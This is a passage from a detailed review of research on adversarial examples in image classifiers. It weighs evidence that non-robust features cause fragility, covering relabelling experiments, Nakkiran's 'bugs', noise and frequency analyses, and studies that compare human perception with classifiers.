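| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. In Restricted ImageNet, dogs make up 118 of the 203 underlying categories, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test images follow those proportions. Training on either relabelled set doesn't encourage that answer, because random labels make all nine classes about equally common and the fixed rule makes a class other than dogs the most common.

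Most of the pictures labelled "frog" showed trucks, ships or cats, so the new network could only learn "frog" from whatever the pictures with that label had in common. If the perturbations had exploited a quirk of the first model that has nothing to do with real frogs, the new network would have learned that quirk and failed to recognise unaltered frogs. It recognised many of them, so the patterns that the attack adds must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs. This supports the stronger version of claim 1, that the fragile part is itself informative.

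Crawford and colleagues replicated the finding on CIFAR-10, reporting 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical scans.

### Leaked robust features

The reasoning above has a gap, at least for the random labels. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate it with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, under an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling reduces the feature's average agreement with the label to zero, but the attack then shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label, which raises the average agreement to 0.1. This signal is very weak but has the correct sign, so a network that learns it will classify unaltered cats and dogs perfectly, using a robust feature that leaked into the training set through the perturbations.

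*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this leakage. Goh took ten provably robust features from a robust linear classifier, each a weighted sum of pixels, and trained a linear model on them alone. With the random labels, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses for comparison, which is the Restricted ImageNet figure. Leakage therefore accounts for at least 23.5 of the 63.3 points, or about a quarter of the improvement over the 10% expected from guessing. The share could be much larger, since a deep network can use robust features that no linear model can express.

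The fixed rule closes the gap by making robust features mislead the network. With two classes, the rule swaps the labels, so the cat-or-dog feature starts with an average agreement of −1, which the attack can raise only to −0.9. A network that relies on this feature will classify every unaltered cat as a dog. In Goh's test, the ten robust features scored 6.81% under the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%.

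Engstrom and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue against the idea that networks rely on the mixtures described earlier, which combine a meaningful, robust signal with useless, fragile noise. If they did, an attack would flip only the noise and leave the signal matching the original class. The new network would then learn to associate that signal with the wrong label, and its accuracy on ordinary images would collapse.

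A network trained on the fixed-rule set could get the labels right in two ways. It could learn the visible content and apply the rule ("things that look like cats are deer"), or it could learn the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues scored its answers against both the true and the shifted labels. It matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted ones 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the faint patterns. When they rebuilt the set by attacking a robust model instead, the match was 5.8% for the true labels and 65.5% for the shifted ones. Small perturbations rarely change a robust model's answer, so they left few faint patterns to learn from.

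### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify images correctly from wrong labels, even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 so briefly that it reached only 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress was labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

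Wallace attributes these results to distillation, in which a network trained on another network's outputs picks up what that network has learned. On this view, the relabelled images work as training data because their labels come from a trained model, not because of anything special about the perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but argue that the second network learns features from the first. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as a frog, and the second network will learn the same association. That association helps on the test set because many frogs sit on something green. If the first network's errors came from patterns that don't occur in real frogs, the second would learn only patterns that don't help on the test set.

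Distillation is a fair description of the experiments, but explaining the fixed-rule result still requires non-robust features. A horse on grass visibly shares something with a frog, whereas in the fixed-rule set every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat, and only the perturbation connects it with real deer. Wallace's objection does limit the result in another way, because the experiment finds features that one trained network already uses and reveals little about what else the photographs contain.

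### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran found perturbations for which the fixed-rule experiment fails. The method attacks one network, f, while keeping ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, on the correct answer. For an image with true label y and target t, it looks for the perturbed image x′ within the budget that minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

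The first term is small when f gives the target label, and the second is small when the other ten networks still give the true label. If a perturbation added a pattern that really predicts "deer", the ten networks should respond to it too, so the second term penalizes such patterns.

Both this attack and ordinary projected gradient descent fooled f on more than 98% of images. They differed greatly in whether they fooled a newly trained network, and in what a network learned from a fixed-rule set built with them:

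| Attack and budget | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned only to match the visible content to the shifted labels. The mistake these perturbations cause is therefore an error specific to one set of weights, which Nakkiran calls a "bug".

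The table also qualifies Ilyas and colleagues' finding that the network relied more on faint patterns than on visible content. With the ordinary L-infinity attack, the network matched the shifted labels far more often than the true ones. Its 23.7% accuracy on true labels is still good evidence for non-robust features, because learning from the visible content would have led it to the wrong answers. But which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and the perturbation budget.

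Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which every adversarial example is a bug. The images are all black or all white, with slight random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised almost all the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then made it fail on nearly every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. The images contain no faint pattern that separates black from white, so the fragility comes from overfitting, in which the network bends its decision boundary around individual training examples.

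Engstrom and colleagues reply that some adversarial examples do come from features, so fixing every bug would not eliminate them. They also see Nakkiran's results as support for their view. Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other models, and training on them doesn't produce a model that classifies ordinary images well, which links transfer to useful features.

Ilyas and colleagues had already found evidence of this link. They built a fixed-rule set by attacking a ResNet-50 and trained networks of five architectures on it. The architectures that learned to classify ordinary test images more accurately from this set were also more vulnerable, when trained on ordinary data, to attacks made on the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's set fits the same trend, since networks learned almost nothing from it and its attacks barely transferred. However, five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture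 that resembles a ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for some other reason.

One such reason may be superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network learns from these combinations. They didn't test this. The new network would also have to pack its features in much the same way as the old one, or it couldn't use the combinations. Stevinson and colleagues did find nearly identical packing when strong correlations in the data forced it, so the idea isn't far-fetched, and the relabelling experiments can't rule it out.

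### How common are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's distinction into a measurement. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting points, and averaged the class probabilities that these gave. They then compared the averages for an image before and after the attack:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

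Here f̃ is the averaged output, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between two ordinary images from the classes concerned. If an attack changes one network's answer from "cat" to "deer" and also changes the answers of the other four, the score is around 1. If the other four networks' outputs hardly change, the score is close to 0, and the attack probably exploited a bug.

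The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, alongside robust accuracy at each budget:

| Budget (L-infinity) | Standard model: robust accuracy | Standard model: score below 0.10 | Robust model: robust accuracy | Robust model: score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
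| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The cut-off is a choice, and a stricter one of 0.01 lowers the share at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues themselves think bugs and features lie on a continuum. But whatever the cut-off, bugs take smaller perturbations to exploit than features do. The same trend appears for photographs of house numbers, where the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

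On a standard model, bugs make up most of the successful attacks at the smallest perturbation budgets. Comparing fragile models by shrinking the budget until their scores differ may therefore measure accidents of training more than the features the models use.

The score counts anything that fools several networks as a feature of the data, so it would also count a weakness shared by all networks of one design, including one due to superposition. Crawford and colleagues give some independent support for their reading. They took images that already fooled a network and applied the slight crops, rotations, flips and colour changes that developers use in training. Ordinary attacks at 16/255 still produced the target label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the images attacked with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label.

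The 0.2% at 8/255 reflects what an ordinary attack happens to find, not the share of fragility that bugs cause. The gradient tends to lead towards features when the perturbation budget allows it. When Nakkiran searched for bugs at the same budget, he found one for 98.6% of images, so almost every image can be attacked through either a bug or a feature.

Crawford and colleagues also found that making bugs rarer left the network nearly as easy to fool. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 3/255, it cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but raised robust accuracy only from 3.7% to 7.5%. The smallest perturbation that could manipulate the network's features stayed at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 for a robust model.

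### Features that only one way of learning can use

All these experiments use supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn without labels. They tried three such methods: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations and measured its accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with ordinary images.

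Li and colleagues used the robustified set and the control set, which they call the non-robust dataset. On CIFAR-10, the robustified images scored at least 0.791 with every method, including supervised learning. The non-robust images did well under supervised learning but scored as low as 0.307 without labels. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection, the lowest scores were 0.672 for the robustified images and 0.134 for the non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than "real" features.

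Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks shared an architecture, but they transferred well between different architectures trained with labels. The poor transfer is partly due to the details of the attack. A contrastive attack in its default form lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a simplified version lowered it to 33.20%.

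The low scores have a less dramatic explanation than the paper's title implies. In a non-robust image, the visible content comes from the random starting picture, and only a faint pattern agrees with the label. Training without labels does nothing to make the network preserve that pattern over the picture's many more prominent features. The linear classifier can only use what the network has preserved, so scores can be low even if the pattern is just as predictive as before.

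Other results from Li and colleagues fit this reading. When they built a non-robust set by attacking a contrastive network, contrastive learning reached 60.02% on it and supervised learning only 18.71%. Each way of learning seems to have its own brittle patterns. This barely weakens Claim 1, which is about classifiers that learned from labels, but the features found in one such classifier may be a poor guide to those in a network that learned mostly without labels.

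### How much of claim 1 survives

The experiments support the narrower claim that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of fragility to small perturbations. Standard classifiers use patterns that predict the label on ordinary photographs but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. The best evidence is the result from images relabelled by a fixed rule, because relying on robust features would lower accuracy in that experiment, and because leakage, mixtures and distillation don't explain the result away. The main remaining rival explanation is superposition, which would change the account of where the patterns come from more than the finding that networks respond to them.

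Non-robust features are not the only cause of fragility. Nakkiran could fool a network on nearly every image without using them, so a network that stopped using them might be no harder to attack. A model's fragility is therefore weak evidence about what it has learned. To find out, a tester would have to check whether the model's adversarial examples also fool separately trained copies, which requires the training data and the means to train more networks.

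The evidence for Claim 2 is only indirect. People would call the relabelled images mislabelled, so the new network learned something other than the content people see first. This doesn't rule out that human vision makes some use of the faint patterns.

Claims 3 and 4 need different experiments. These studies tested networks only on images from the usual test set or digital perturbations of them. Nobody tested a network trained on relabelled images on images with fog, from a new camera or from a different viewpoint to see whether the same features failed. Even *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which looks for harm from non-robust features in unmodified photographs, takes those photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

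Ilyas and colleagues came close to testing claim 3 when they ran the networks trained on their relabelled sets on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set on which classifiers usually lose some accuracy. The results don't support the claim. The fixed-rule network scored 44%, about the same as before, and the random-label network scored 55%, down from 63.3%. Both did better than the usual relation between the two test sets would predict. The shift is mild, so the results don't show how the networks would handle fog or photographs from another continent, but patterns that a perturbation of two or three steps per pixel can reverse can evidently survive some changes in the source of the photographs.

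On claim 4, these experiments applied every perturbation directly to the image file. The bugs probably wouldn't work well on a sticker, since most of them disappear after a slight rotation or change of colour. Non-robust features held up better under those changes, but a two-degree rotation on a computer is much gentler than printing an image and photographing it from fifty metres away.

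## Measurements with random noise and frequency filters

Random noise can be used to test claim 3 without an attacker. Every camera sensor adds some noise, which isn't aimed at any network's weak points. If noise and tiny perturbations cause errors for the same reason, a classifier's accuracy on noisy images should predict how close its nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made this prediction with a simple formula and checked it against real networks.

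### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and everything beyond it is an error. The region of errors is then a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat surface. Let d be the L2 distance from the image to the boundary. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value a separate random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the image across it. That part is itself a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image becomes an error when the draw exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

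$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 24 times farther away, at σ√n = 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54, because the noise affects all 3,072 values. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 0.23 changes each value by about one step out of 255, whereas the noise typically changes each by about 25.

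Lowering the classifier's error rate in noise increases the distance to the nearest error surprisingly little. If the rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance grows only from 0.23 to about 0.48.

This derivation does not involve features. A network that has learned only the outline of a truck will still have an error at a distance of 0.23 if its boundary is flat and it mislabels one noisy copy in a hundred. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are unsurprising, given how classifiers perform in noise.

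The formula is also consistent with non-robust features. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a classifier that averages ten thousand weak features also has a flat boundary, so the formula holds exactly for it. The formula relates errors under noise to errors under attack, but it doesn't explain why the network mislabels one noisy copy in a hundred. The noise may be drowning out faint patterns that the network relies on, or the boundary may be in the wrong place.

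Real boundaries are curved, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error regions of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, at least half of those copies have an error within −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Any shape other than a half-space puts errors closer. But the theorem limits distances from the noisy copies, so the original image could in principle be further from its nearest error. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) has a similar theorem for artificial data on a sphere, where even a small rate of ordinary errors means that the average distance to the nearest error must be short. A network with 29 million parameters and a much simpler one showed a similar relation between error rate and average distance.

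### How closely real networks follow the formula

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained normally and some on noisy images, and one robust CIFAR-10 model. They took medians over groups of 50 images, and most were close to the formula's prediction. The robust model deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

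The formula fits single images less closely. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, but an attack found one at 0.189. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attack found an error further away than the formula predicts. Attacks can miss the nearest error, so every measured distance is an upper limit on the distance to that error.

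The training results are better evidence for a link because they involve an intervention. Training on noisy images increased the distance to the nearest errors, and adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy images, though each method helped most with the problem it was designed for.

Handwritten digits are an exception. An adversarially trained MNIST model withstood tiny L-infinity perturbations but did worse than a standard model under random noise. Its accuracy was 78.2% under Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for the standard model, and 27.5% compared with 81.4% under "pepper" noise, which corrupts random pixels. The model had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes but not large ones. High robust accuracy can therefore come from a strategy that works only against small changes.

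Noise can also expose defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to stop attacks, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only hid the gradient, so standard attacks missed errors that were still there. A noise test needs no gradient, so it would have been an easy way to raise doubts about them.

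### What a noise test misses

A classifier can pass a noise test even when there are errors very close to the input. When the nearest error is 0.23 away, the formula gives an error rate below one in 10³⁰ for noise with σ = 0.02. This noise has a typical length of 1.1, nearly five times the distance to the error, but almost none of it is in the direction of the boundary.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the same effect in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. Their attack fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 94.2% of the ImageNet images they tried. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the one the attack had needed. Only 2.5% of the images were misclassified under any of the random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with networks that distinguished two classes at a time, the share was 0.17% for perturbations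 up to twice as long as the attack's, 2.57% for five times and 40.57% for ten times.

The last figure is much higher than it would be if the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found. In that case, 2,000 tries would find an error for only about one image in 30,000. The attack probably often missed the closest error, or the boundaries curve towards the images. Either way, the formula is a better guide to the typical scale of distances than to the distance for any one image.

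Frequent errors under noise therefore imply that there are errors close to the original input, but few errors under weak noise are almost no evidence that a model resists attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a correct answer under random perturbations as a measure in its own right and ranks 229 trained models by it.

### Patterns that people can hardly see

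Frequency filters can show whether a network relies on fine or coarse detail, which random noise can't do because it affects both. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and shade, and high-frequency waves make up fine texture and sharp edges. A high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail, and a low-pass filter keeps only the coarse shapes.

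In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. With only the highest frequencies left, the images looked almost blank, and the researchers had to boost the contrast for display. With 1,000 classes to choose from, a network still classified more than 50% of these images correctly. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was above 30%.

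This result supports part of claim 1 without using an attack. Ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that are too faint for people to notice, and networks can learn them. But Yin and colleagues trained these networks on images containing only these patterns, so the result doesn't show how much a network relies on them when the rest of the image is available. The result is weaker evidence for claim 2. People can't make out what the filtered images show at their original contrast, but the same frequencies help form the edges in an ordinary photograph, and people certainly use those edges.

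Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to images, always with the same L2 norm, and recorded the error rate at each frequency. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model was sensitive to every frequency except the very lowest. Adversarial training and noise training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Some waves could serve as crude attacks, since adding one with an L2 norm of 24 to ImageNet pictures could cut accuracy below 10%, although people could still recognise the contents.

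### Training that helps with blur and hurts in fog

If claim 3 were true of all natural changes, adversarial training should help with all of them. Yin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with fifteen common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. They also tested AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mix of ordinary image edits chosen to improve accuracy on unaltered images. They removed its contrast and brightness edits to keep the comparison fair. The table gives a selection of the results, averaged over severities:

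| Test images | Standard | Adversarial training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all fifteen corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

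Adversarial training helped greatly with grain and blur but reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast. Ford and colleagues had found the same split, and the effect in their results depended heavily on severity. Under the most severe contrast change, the standard model's accuracy was 85.66% and the robust model's was 55.29%. Under the most severe fog, the figures were 76.58% and 44.17%. These gaps of more than 30 points are much larger than the gap on unaltered images, so the robust model's lower general accuracy doesn't fully explain them.

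Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how one averages the results. It raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%. But the usual benchmark score divides a model's error on each corruption by the standard model's error before averaging, and on that score the adversarially trained model was 8% worse than the standard one. The standard model makes few mistakes in fog, so the adversarially trained model's extra mistakes there make its error 2.7 times as high. Neither average shows that testers who expect fog should choose a different model from those who expect sensor grain.

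Yin and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones. Noise and many kinds of blur mainly change the high frequencies, so the trained network classifies noisy and blurred images more accurately. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies, which the network now relies on more. If this is right, claim 3 is partly true, because noise and blur disrupt some of the fragile patterns that attackers use. Fog and low contrast do most of their damage by changing other patterns.

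Yin and colleagues then tested their own explanation by training a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If frequency were what mattered, this training should have improved the network's accuracy on the synthetic fog itself. Instead, accuracy fell at every severity, from 96.06% to 90.90% in the lightest fog and from 74.29% to 46.26% in the heaviest, although the network did become less sensitive to single low-frequency waves.

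Yin and colleagues suspect that low frequencies are different because they carry most of the content of natural images. A network can't ignore coarse shapes as easily as fine detail and still recognize the image. Whatever the reason, matching the frequencies of a natural change was not enough to prepare the network for it.

Non-robust features include coarser patterns as well as fine detail. Attacks on the standard model spread across all frequencies, so they had a larger share of fine detail than natural images, but also coarser components. Attacks on the robust model were mostly low-frequency. The standard model's sensitivity at middle frequencies helps explain why defences that strip out fine detail, such as JPEG compression, have failed, since an attacker can use coarser patterns instead.

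### A dispute over what to measure

Critics of Ilyas and colleagues, including a co-author of both the noise study and the Fourier study, used these results to argue that research on adversarial examples is too narrow. They see reliance on non-robust features as a special case of a well-known problem, that classifiers rely on superficial patterns and fail when those patterns change. They regard an attack as just the worst possible change in the data. The critics say adversarially trained models shouldn't be called "robust", because these models have swapped one set of superficial patterns for another. They want researchers to build harder and more varied test sets instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations.

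Ilyas and colleagues accepted most of this. They agreed that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small part of what classifiers should withstand, and they welcomed the high-frequency result as another example of useful patterns that people can't interpret. But they disputed that their explanation was already the common view. They said researchers had mostly attributed errors on noisy inputs to flaws that better models would remove, rather than to features that predict the label.

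The two sides could agree on so much because they were defending different claims. Ilyas and colleagues were arguing for claims 1 and 2, and fog has little bearing on either. The critics were arguing about how to make classifiers reliable, which depends on claim 3. Their case is stronger on that question, since the fog and contrast results show that training against tiny perturbations can make a natural problem much worse, although later comparisons with more models and more kinds of shift are less clear-cut. The critics' general principle isn't enough to support claim 3, though. Two failures can both come from superficial patterns without coming from the same ones, just as two patients can both have infections and need different drugs.

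### Photographs that only a robust model gets right

For *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one on ImageNet's 50,000 unaltered validation images. The standard model was right on 76.15% of them and the robust one, trained with an L2 budget of 1, on 70.4%. But on 2,140 images, or 4.28%, the robust model was right and the standard one was wrong. Zhang and colleagues call these images "jammed", on the theory that non-robust features mislead the standard model and the robust model ignores them. For other pairs of models, the share of jammed images was between 3.1% and 5.3%.

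That share is hard to interpret without a baseline, because any two classifiers disagree on some images. Two studies that are not about attacks provide one. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared two standard ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting points. Exactly one of the two was right on 8.50% of ImageNet images, or about 4.25% each way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied the new mistakes that appear when a company replaces one classifier with another, and measured the same quantity for other pairs.

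| Model that is wrong | Model that is right | Share of ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | 4.28% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Another standard ResNet-50 | about 4.25% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-18 | 4.89% |
| Standard ResNet-18 | Robust ResNet-18 | 4.90% |
| Standard ResNet-18 | Another standard ResNet-18 | 6.44% |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the first. The standard ResNet-18 was right on 69.8% of images, almost the same as the robust ResNet-50, and it corrected slightly more of a standard ResNet-50's mistakes. Some of that difference arises because the ResNet-50 in that row was about two points less accurate than Zhang and colleagues'. Since an ordinary, weaker model corrects about as many mistakes as a robust one, the number of jammed images is not evidence that non-robust features cause the mistakes.

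Zhang and colleagues also applied a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, to the images in the jammed set. This raised the standard model's accuracy on them from 0% to 31.8%. On images that both models had classified correctly, the same filter lowered the standard model's accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. They take this as evidence that fine detail was misleading the network.

The selection guarantees at least the direction of both changes. Zhang and colleagues chose jammed images that the standard model gets wrong, so its accuracy on them starts at 0% and no filter could lower it. Accuracy on the other set starts at 100% and could not rise. Many jammed images are probably borderline cases, where almost any change would alter the prediction. The standard model's average confidence was 0.517 in its wrong answers on the jammed images and 0.661 in its right answers where only the robust model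 was wrong. A proper control would apply the same filter to images that only a second standard model gets right. If about 30% of those recovered too, the recovery of the jammed images would not be evidence of anything special about robust models.

The filter would also not be a useful remedy. It recovers 31.8% of the jammed images, a gain of about 680 correct answers, but it lowers accuracy to 85.1% on the images that both models had got right, a loss of about 4,900.

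Cropping had a similar effect. Trimming 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed set and 873 new ones into it. Zhang and colleagues call this a "Substitution Paradox", in which the weakness moves to other images instead of disappearing. This is less paradoxical if most images in the set are near the decision boundary, because a slight change would then alter which images fall on the wrong side but leave their number about the same.

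In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail from a jammed image with the coarse shapes of an image that both models had classified correctly. If the fine detail carried a pattern that the network classified as the jammed image's wrong label, the hybrid should often have received that label too. It did in only 0.17% of cases, compared with about 0.1% expected from picking one of 1,000 classes at random. Recombining a jammed image's own parts preserved the error in 99.9% of cases, so the process of splitting and recombining images doesn't explain the low rate.

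Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse shapes of the image it came from. That is possible, but their test could also have missed weaker effects. Both networks classified the host images correctly, so a pattern could make the wrong label more probable without changing the prediction. Measuring that increase in probability would have been more sensitive.

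Ambiguous labels could also explain these errors. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even when it shows several things, so a network that predicts "cherries" for a picture labelled "dog" may have identified the other object in view. Grafting fine detail wouldn't transfer that mistake, but cropping might correct it. Zhang and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre raised accuracy on the jammed images, and they suggest that the misleading cues often lie near the edges or in the object's surroundings. Such cues might be large, visible spurious features rather than non-robust ones.

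These experiments provide little evidence for or against claim 3. Some errors on unaltered photographs may come from non-robust features, but the jammed set doesn't isolate those errors. The jammed sets of two architectures also typically overlapped by less than 15% of their combined size, which suggests that the errors depend at least as much on the network as on the photograph.

### Would nature ever produce an adversarial example?

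An attacker's perturbation might produce an image that no camera would ever record. This is nearly impossible to check with photographs because nobody can define the set of all realistic ones. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided the problem with a program that draws curves from lists of numbers. The network has to tell whether each curve crosses itself. The program can compute the right answer for any curve, and every image it can draw counts as realistic.

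Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these drawings, about 55 times the size of ImageNet's training set. It classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly. An attack that changed the pixels directly, with an L2 budget of 0.15, cut accuracy to 12.86%, even though people could hardly see the changes. They then let the attacker change only the numbers behind the curve, so that every attacked image was still a drawing the program could produce, and recomputed the right answer after each change. Across the nine budgets they tried, the lowest accuracy was 94.8%. Restricting the attack to realistic images removed more than 90% of the errors.

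The remaining errors tended to involve curves that nearly touched or barely crossed, where a person would hesitate too. The pixel attack, by contrast, worked on both easy and hard drawings.

The same network also scored 98.72% on drawings from a different program, whose curves had a different mathematical form. This mild natural shift barely affected the network, even though it was extremely fragile to tiny perturbations. One example doesn't establish that this combination is common, but it shows that such fragility doesn't always come with weakness to natural change.

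Training on noisy drawings raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. Kindermans and Staats attribute this to noise enlarging the set of familiar images to include the attacked ones. Noise training becomes less effective as images grow. When they doubled the width and height of the drawings and scaled the attack to match, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was 88.52%. Photographs are far larger and more varied, and noise training has helped much less with them. Sutton and colleagues found that it barely reduced vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy substantially.

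The drawings also lack the sensor grain, lens defects and compression found in camera images, so Kindermans and Staats treat some changes that real cameras often make as unrealistic. Random grain of ordinary strength is unlikely to imitate an attack, because so little of it points toward the decision boundary. More structured changes are a greater concern because they alter every image in a similar way and may weaken the same faint patterns each time.

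Ford and colleagues found one such change by accident. Their ImageNet network, trained on noisy images, correctly classified 57% of the noisiest test images but only 10% of the published copies, which were JPEG files. People find it hard to see any difference between the two versions. The drop came from a file format that most cameras use, with no attacker involved. Compression would do less harm to clear photographs, since these images were already full of noise, but a tester who skips the compression step used in the field could miss a failure of this size.

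## Experiments comparing people with classifiers

Claim 2 is that people do not use the features that make classifiers fragile, but "use" could mean several things. People might detect a faint pattern when they look for it, as most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants could at 8/255. The pattern might also sway their judgement of what a picture shows. Or they might rely on it, so that removing or reversing it would cause them to make mistakes. Standard classifiers rely on such patterns, but a person could detect one, or even be slightly swayed by it, without relying on it.

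### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given an adversarial image. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total, and each image stayed on the screen until the participant answered. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 images and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

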